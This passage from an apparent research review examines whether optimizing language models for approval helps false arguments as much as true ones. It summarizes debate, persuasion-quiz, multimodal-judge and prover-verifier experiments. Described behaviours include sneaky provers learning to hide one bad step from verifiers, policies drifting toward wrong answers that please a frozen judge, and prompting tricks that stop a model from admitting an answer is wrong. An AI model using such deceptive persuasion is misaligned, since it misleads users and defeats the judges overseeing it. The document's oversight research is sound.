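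A developer without gold labels could notice some of these failures. If the critic wins on almost every problem, the developer will see it in the rewards and can shorten the critiques or add a rebuttal. But if the critic wins a third of its debates, the developer can't tell from the rewards whether it is finding real errors in a third of the solutions or persuading the judge to reject correct answers.

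## Do honest arguments gain as much from optimization as false ones?

Training rewards a critic's real and invented objections alike, so it helps the judge only if the critic improves faster at demonstrating real errors than at making invented ones believable. The same is true of any argument optimized for approval. If a model is optimized equally to argue for right answers and for wrong ones, its truth advantage (how much more persuasive it is when arguing for right answers) could grow, stay the same or shrink.

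If optimization makes honest and false arguments more persuasive by the same amount, a debate between two copies of the model stays as informative as before. But a judge who hears one argument at a time will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, so the false positive rate rises even though the truth advantage hasn't changed.

### Measuring both sides

A direct answer requires acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers, before and after the same optimization. Many of the experiments described so far lack some of these data. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor always argued for conviction, and the political experiments had no gold labels. Khan and colleagues measured both sides. They found that the truth advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters, but that best-of-n helped lone consultants more when they argued for wrong answers. The judge's accuracy stayed about the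 same after Radhakrishnan's debaters were trained, which suggests that their truth advantage hardly changed.

The totals that Wen and colleagues reported for human judges are also enough to work out both sides. Approval counts the accepted answers, right and wrong. The judges' error rate counts the accepted wrong answers and the rejected right ones. If policy accuracy stays constant, half the sum of the two changes is the growth in accepted wrong answers, and half the difference is the growth in accepted right answers:

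| Setting | Accepted right answers (points, share of all outputs) | Accepted wrong answers (points, share of all outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | −4.8 | +10.8 |
| Reading, general reward | +1.0 | +8.4 |
| Programming | about 0 | +14.4 |

Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. These figures are approximate because accuracy changed slightly. The drop of 4.8 points could be due to chance. The reading policies also did not have most of the story, so they had little real evidence to add.

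Sometimes only wrong answers have room to gain approval. Before training in Zhou's experiment on grade-school mathematics, about 20% of the answers were right, and the judge approved 72% of all answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so it must have already accepted almost every right answer. Any further increase in approval had to come from wrong answers, however much the arguments for the right ones improved.

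### Claude and paid human persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured truthful and deceptive persuasion in the same quiz. In the main experiment, 888 people answered ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz-takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz-takers chose the assigned answer. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3.

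The table shows how much each persuader changed people's accuracy compared with people working alone. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, calculated here from the group averages.

| Persuader | Truthful (points) | Deceptive (points) | Truthful (log-odds) | Deceptive (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | +7.8 | −7.8 | +0.41 | −0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 | +0.69 | −0.65 |
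| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 | −17.5 | +0.51 | −0.80 |

Measured in log-odds, greater persuasiveness helped truthful and deceptive persuaders about equally. Replacing a human with Claude added 0.28 to the truthful effect and 0.30 to the deceptive one, and Claude's two total effects were almost equal. Claude's deceptive effect is larger in percentage points, but people working alone already got 70.2% of the answers right, so a truthful persuader could add at most 29.8 points, while a deceptive one could remove up to 70.2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have compressed the truthful gains, and log-odds only partly correct for it.

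DeepSeek's deceptive effect is larger on either scale. However, the DeepSeek quiz replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories, and people working alone got 75.3% right, so its results are not directly comparable with Claude's. Both models were only following prompts, and the experiments compare more persuasive advisers with less persuasive ones, so they provide only indirect evidence about optimization.

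Claude became less persuasive over the ten questions, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. The share of quiz-takers who chose its wrong answer fell by 1.58 percentage points per question, or about 14 points from the first question to the last. When it argued for right answers, the share fell by 0.45 points per question, which could be chance. Human persuaders did not lose influence whether they argued for right or wrong answers.

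Some quiz-takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Afterwards, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. So the truth advantage can grow because the judge learns about the adviser, even if the arguments stay the same. A frozen model judge that assesses each answer separately cannot learn this way during RL.

An analysis of the chats linked part of Claude's lead over humans to emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "completely". This is only a correlation. DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. If emphatic words help, they should help a liar as much as an honest adviser.

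### What the listener already knows

The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that the advantage of true arguments over false ones depends on the listener's knowledge. In the first two experiments, GPT-4.5 began with questions that participants had answered confidently. When it disagreed with them on the first question, it persuaded them 84% of the time if its answer was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On the questions where participants were least sure, this advantage disappeared. In the first experiment, true arguments about those questions succeeded 76% of the time and false ones 82%, a difference that could be due to chance.

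The researchers' explanation for the difference is that participants who know little about a question have little to check an argument against. In a later experiment, some participants received only a hint naming an answer, with no reasons, and these hints showed no truth advantage. This fits the explanation, since such a hint contains nothing to check.

If this is right, optimization is most dangerous on the questions where people most need advice. On those questions, a true argument and a false one start out about equally convincing, so even a small extra gain for the false one would put it ahead.

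### A lower threshold or worse discrimination?

A judge may accept more wrong answers because it has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because it has become more lenient towards every answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in 14 judges that read images as well as text.

The judges assessed answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. Of the answers, 84 were right and 96 were wrong. The judge saw each answer alone or with supporting text by GPT-5.4 mini, which was a plain explanation, the reasoning that had led to the answer, or an argument written with one of 41 persuasion techniques. These are the averages:

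| Text added to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Suppose the judge has an internal score for how right each answer seems, and accepts every answer above a threshold. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, estimates two quantities from the rejection rates. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R the share of right answers rejected, then

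- discrimination: d′ = z(W) − z(R)
- threshold: c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination is the distance between the average scores of right and wrong answers. A lower c means a more lenient judge.

With the averages in the table, adding a plain explanation lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ changes only from 0.54 to 0.61. When Cai and colleagues calculated the values for each judge separately, the threshold also fell clearly, and the average change in discrimination was too small to distinguish from zero. True and false answers therefore gained about equally from an explanation. The calculation can't show whether the judges lowered their standards or the explanations made every answer look better, because both would produce the same verdicts.

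Here too, the choice of scale determines whether the truth advantage appears to shrink or grow. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers narrowed from 19.1 to 17.1 percentage points, while d′ rose slightly. Neither change is large enough to mean much.

Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3%, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. Leniency is easier to correct than a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since a developer can make the judge stricter. Telling ten of the judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average, although it didn't help every judge.

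Individual judges also differed. With a plain explanation, GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers (38.5% instead of 28.1%) and fewer right ones (16.7% instead of 22.6%), so it got better at telling them apart. But on a separate set of questions, explanations made it accept more wrong answers.

### Why persuasion did no better than plain explanation

The judges seem to have responded to specific support for the answer, which a plain explanation already provided. Generic text without such support made them slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much stricter.

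Three language models rated how rhetorical each of the 41 techniques was, and the ratings did not correlate with how much a technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, while a technique that packed in information, rated the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4 points.

But nobody had optimized these arguments against the judges. GPT-5.4 mini followed instructions to use each technique, and Cai and colleagues averaged the results over all of them. Which techniques worked also varied widely between judges. Best-of-n or RL against a single judge could find whatever works on that judge, so the result doesn't rule out that optimized persuasion would beat plain explanation.

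### Training helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a direct test, in which RL was used to optimize right and wrong solutions against the same judge. A model from the GPT-4 family wrote solutions to grade-school math problems in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for right solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it.

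The rewards used gold labels. If V is the difference between a solution's score and the average score in its batch, the reward was

- V, if the solution scored above average and its correctness matched the role;
- −V, if it scored above average but its correctness did not match the role;
- −1, if it scored no better than average.

In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on right and wrong solutions, including some from earlier provers. They then froze the verifier and trained a new prover against it.

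Within a round, both provers became steadily more convincing, but the sneaky prover caught up. In the first few rounds, its wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's right ones, so the truth advantage fell to zero. Retraining the verifier on those wrong solutions restored the advantage, and the next sneaky prover needed more steps to remove it. Which side appears to benefit from optimization can therefore depend on whether the judge is frozen or regularly retrained.

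The helpful and sneaky provers shared one network, which might have slowed the sneaky one, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained sneaky provers separately. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, these separately trained provers could not find an exploit within 8,000 steps in the rounds after the first. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable for several more rounds.

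The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, as in ordinary RL on approval. The prover had no assigned role, so it was free to give right or wrong answers. Strong optimization against a frozen verifier led it towards wrong ones, and in early rounds training continued until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. Retraining the verifier generally delayed this collapse in accuracy, and verifiers of some sizes eventually prevented it for the full 8,000 steps.

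People responded in much the same way as the verifier. With 45 seconds per solution, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds and the sneaky prover's less accurately, even though the training used no human verdicts. The result for the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study with design flaws, so we can't tell which prover gained more with people.

Later sneaky solutions also contained fewer errors. When GPT-4 rated small portions of each wrong solution, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating stayed very low. The sneaky prover was learning to write mostly correct solutions with one bad step. The truth advantage over these solutions depends on whether the judge can find that step.

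Correct solutions do not automatically become convincing either. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. An honest model may therefore need some optimization for clarity just to keep the advantage of being right.

### A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth

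In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to persuade a judge of the truth. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using gold labels. In one version, the critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, and did so reasonably well. In the other, the critic was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions and attack wrong ones. Its reward rose only slowly in this version.

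The model could evidently recognize wrong solutions, but it had trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have held too firmly to its first assessment. The judge may also have ruled correctly on the easy solutions from the start, leaving mostly hard cases for the critic to improve.

This is not evidence that false arguments are easier to learn, because Kenton and colleagues did not train a matching critic that was rewarded when the judge reached the wrong verdict. A judge whose verdicts were noisy or hard to change would slow that critic's learning too.

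### Why truth starts ahead, and why it may lose its lead

Honesty training may make a model worse at arguing for false answers at first, which would leave the false side more room to improve. This handicap can be easy to remove. In a small test on abstract algebra, GPT-4 by default admitted or hinted that the answer it had to defend was wrong. It almost stopped doing this when prompts had it first list mistakes that could lead to the wrong answer, then choose one, and finally write out the solution as a confident student would.

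The honesty explanation fits Khan and colleagues' consultants, whose false arguments gained more from best-of-n. It fits the quiz less well, because Claude deceived people more effectively than paid humans did, even though Anthropic trains it to be honest. It probably doesn't explain the sneaky prover's progress, since Kirchner and colleagues started from models with only light fine-tuning on mathematical text.

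Models may also argue better for what they believe, as Carro and colleagues found in both consultancy and debate. But in the debates, their judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers conclude that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part. Models trained on similar text probably share many beliefs, so a debater defending its own view is often defending the judge's view too. Some of the debater's advantage may therefore come from the judge's agreement, and optimizing the debater would not increase that part.

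Carro and colleagues also let models choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them. The models often switched to the judge's side. If a policy learned to do this during RL on approval, a judge with false beliefs would reward it for repeating those beliefs. An advantage for sincere arguments also favors the false answer whenever the model sincerely believes it.

Evidence that the judge can check should help the honest side, because a liar has less of it. Khan and colleagues' debates with verified quotations fit this, as does the larger truth advantage that Jones and colleagues found when participants were confident. But the judges in Cai and colleagues' study could check every explanation against the image, and explanations still helped wrong answers about as much as right ones.

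Those judges did use the images, since replacing them with blank ones reduced the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition. But real visual evidence could also help a wrong answer. In a further test, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 57.5% of those with a plain one. Adding a red box around the object that the wrong answer named lowered the rejection rate to 50.3%, even though correctly marking the object did not make the answer right. Evidence seems to favour the honest side only when the judge checks whether it supports the conclusion.

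A policy that can choose among many wrong answers can pick the one that is easiest to defend. In the earlier model of selection, this would give false arguments the wider spread. The results of Kirchner and colleagues fit this explanation best. Their sneaky prover could choose any wrong answer, whereas Khan and colleagues assigned each dishonest debater a particular one. That difference might explain why the truth advantage shrank in Kirchner's study and grew in Khan's, but the studies also differed in their tasks, the strength of optimization and whether the judge heard an opponent.

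### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could adapt the prover experiment by training two separate copies of a model, one to defend right answers and the other to defend wrong ones. Both would train for the same number of steps against the same frozen judge. The questions should leave room for both acceptance rates to rise, and a second judge that takes no part in training should assess the results too. The researchers could then change one feature at a time:

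| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training for honesty | Start with a model that already argues well for wrong answers | The false side gains less |
| Belief | Use questions on which the model is confidently wrong | The false side starts ahead |
| Verifiable evidence | Stop marking which quotations are genuine | The true side loses some of its advantage |
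| More ways to be wrong | Assign one wrong answer instead of letting the model choose | The false side gains less |

For the belief test, the researchers would also need to vary the judge's beliefs, or they could mistake an advantage that comes from the judge for one that comes from the debater.

Finding out why the false side improves faster would require training both sides until they stopped improving. If the only reason were that the false side started out bad at lying, it should at most catch up with the true side. If it overtook the true side, wrong answers would have to have some other advantage, such as the false side's freedom to choose the wrong answer that is easiest to defend.
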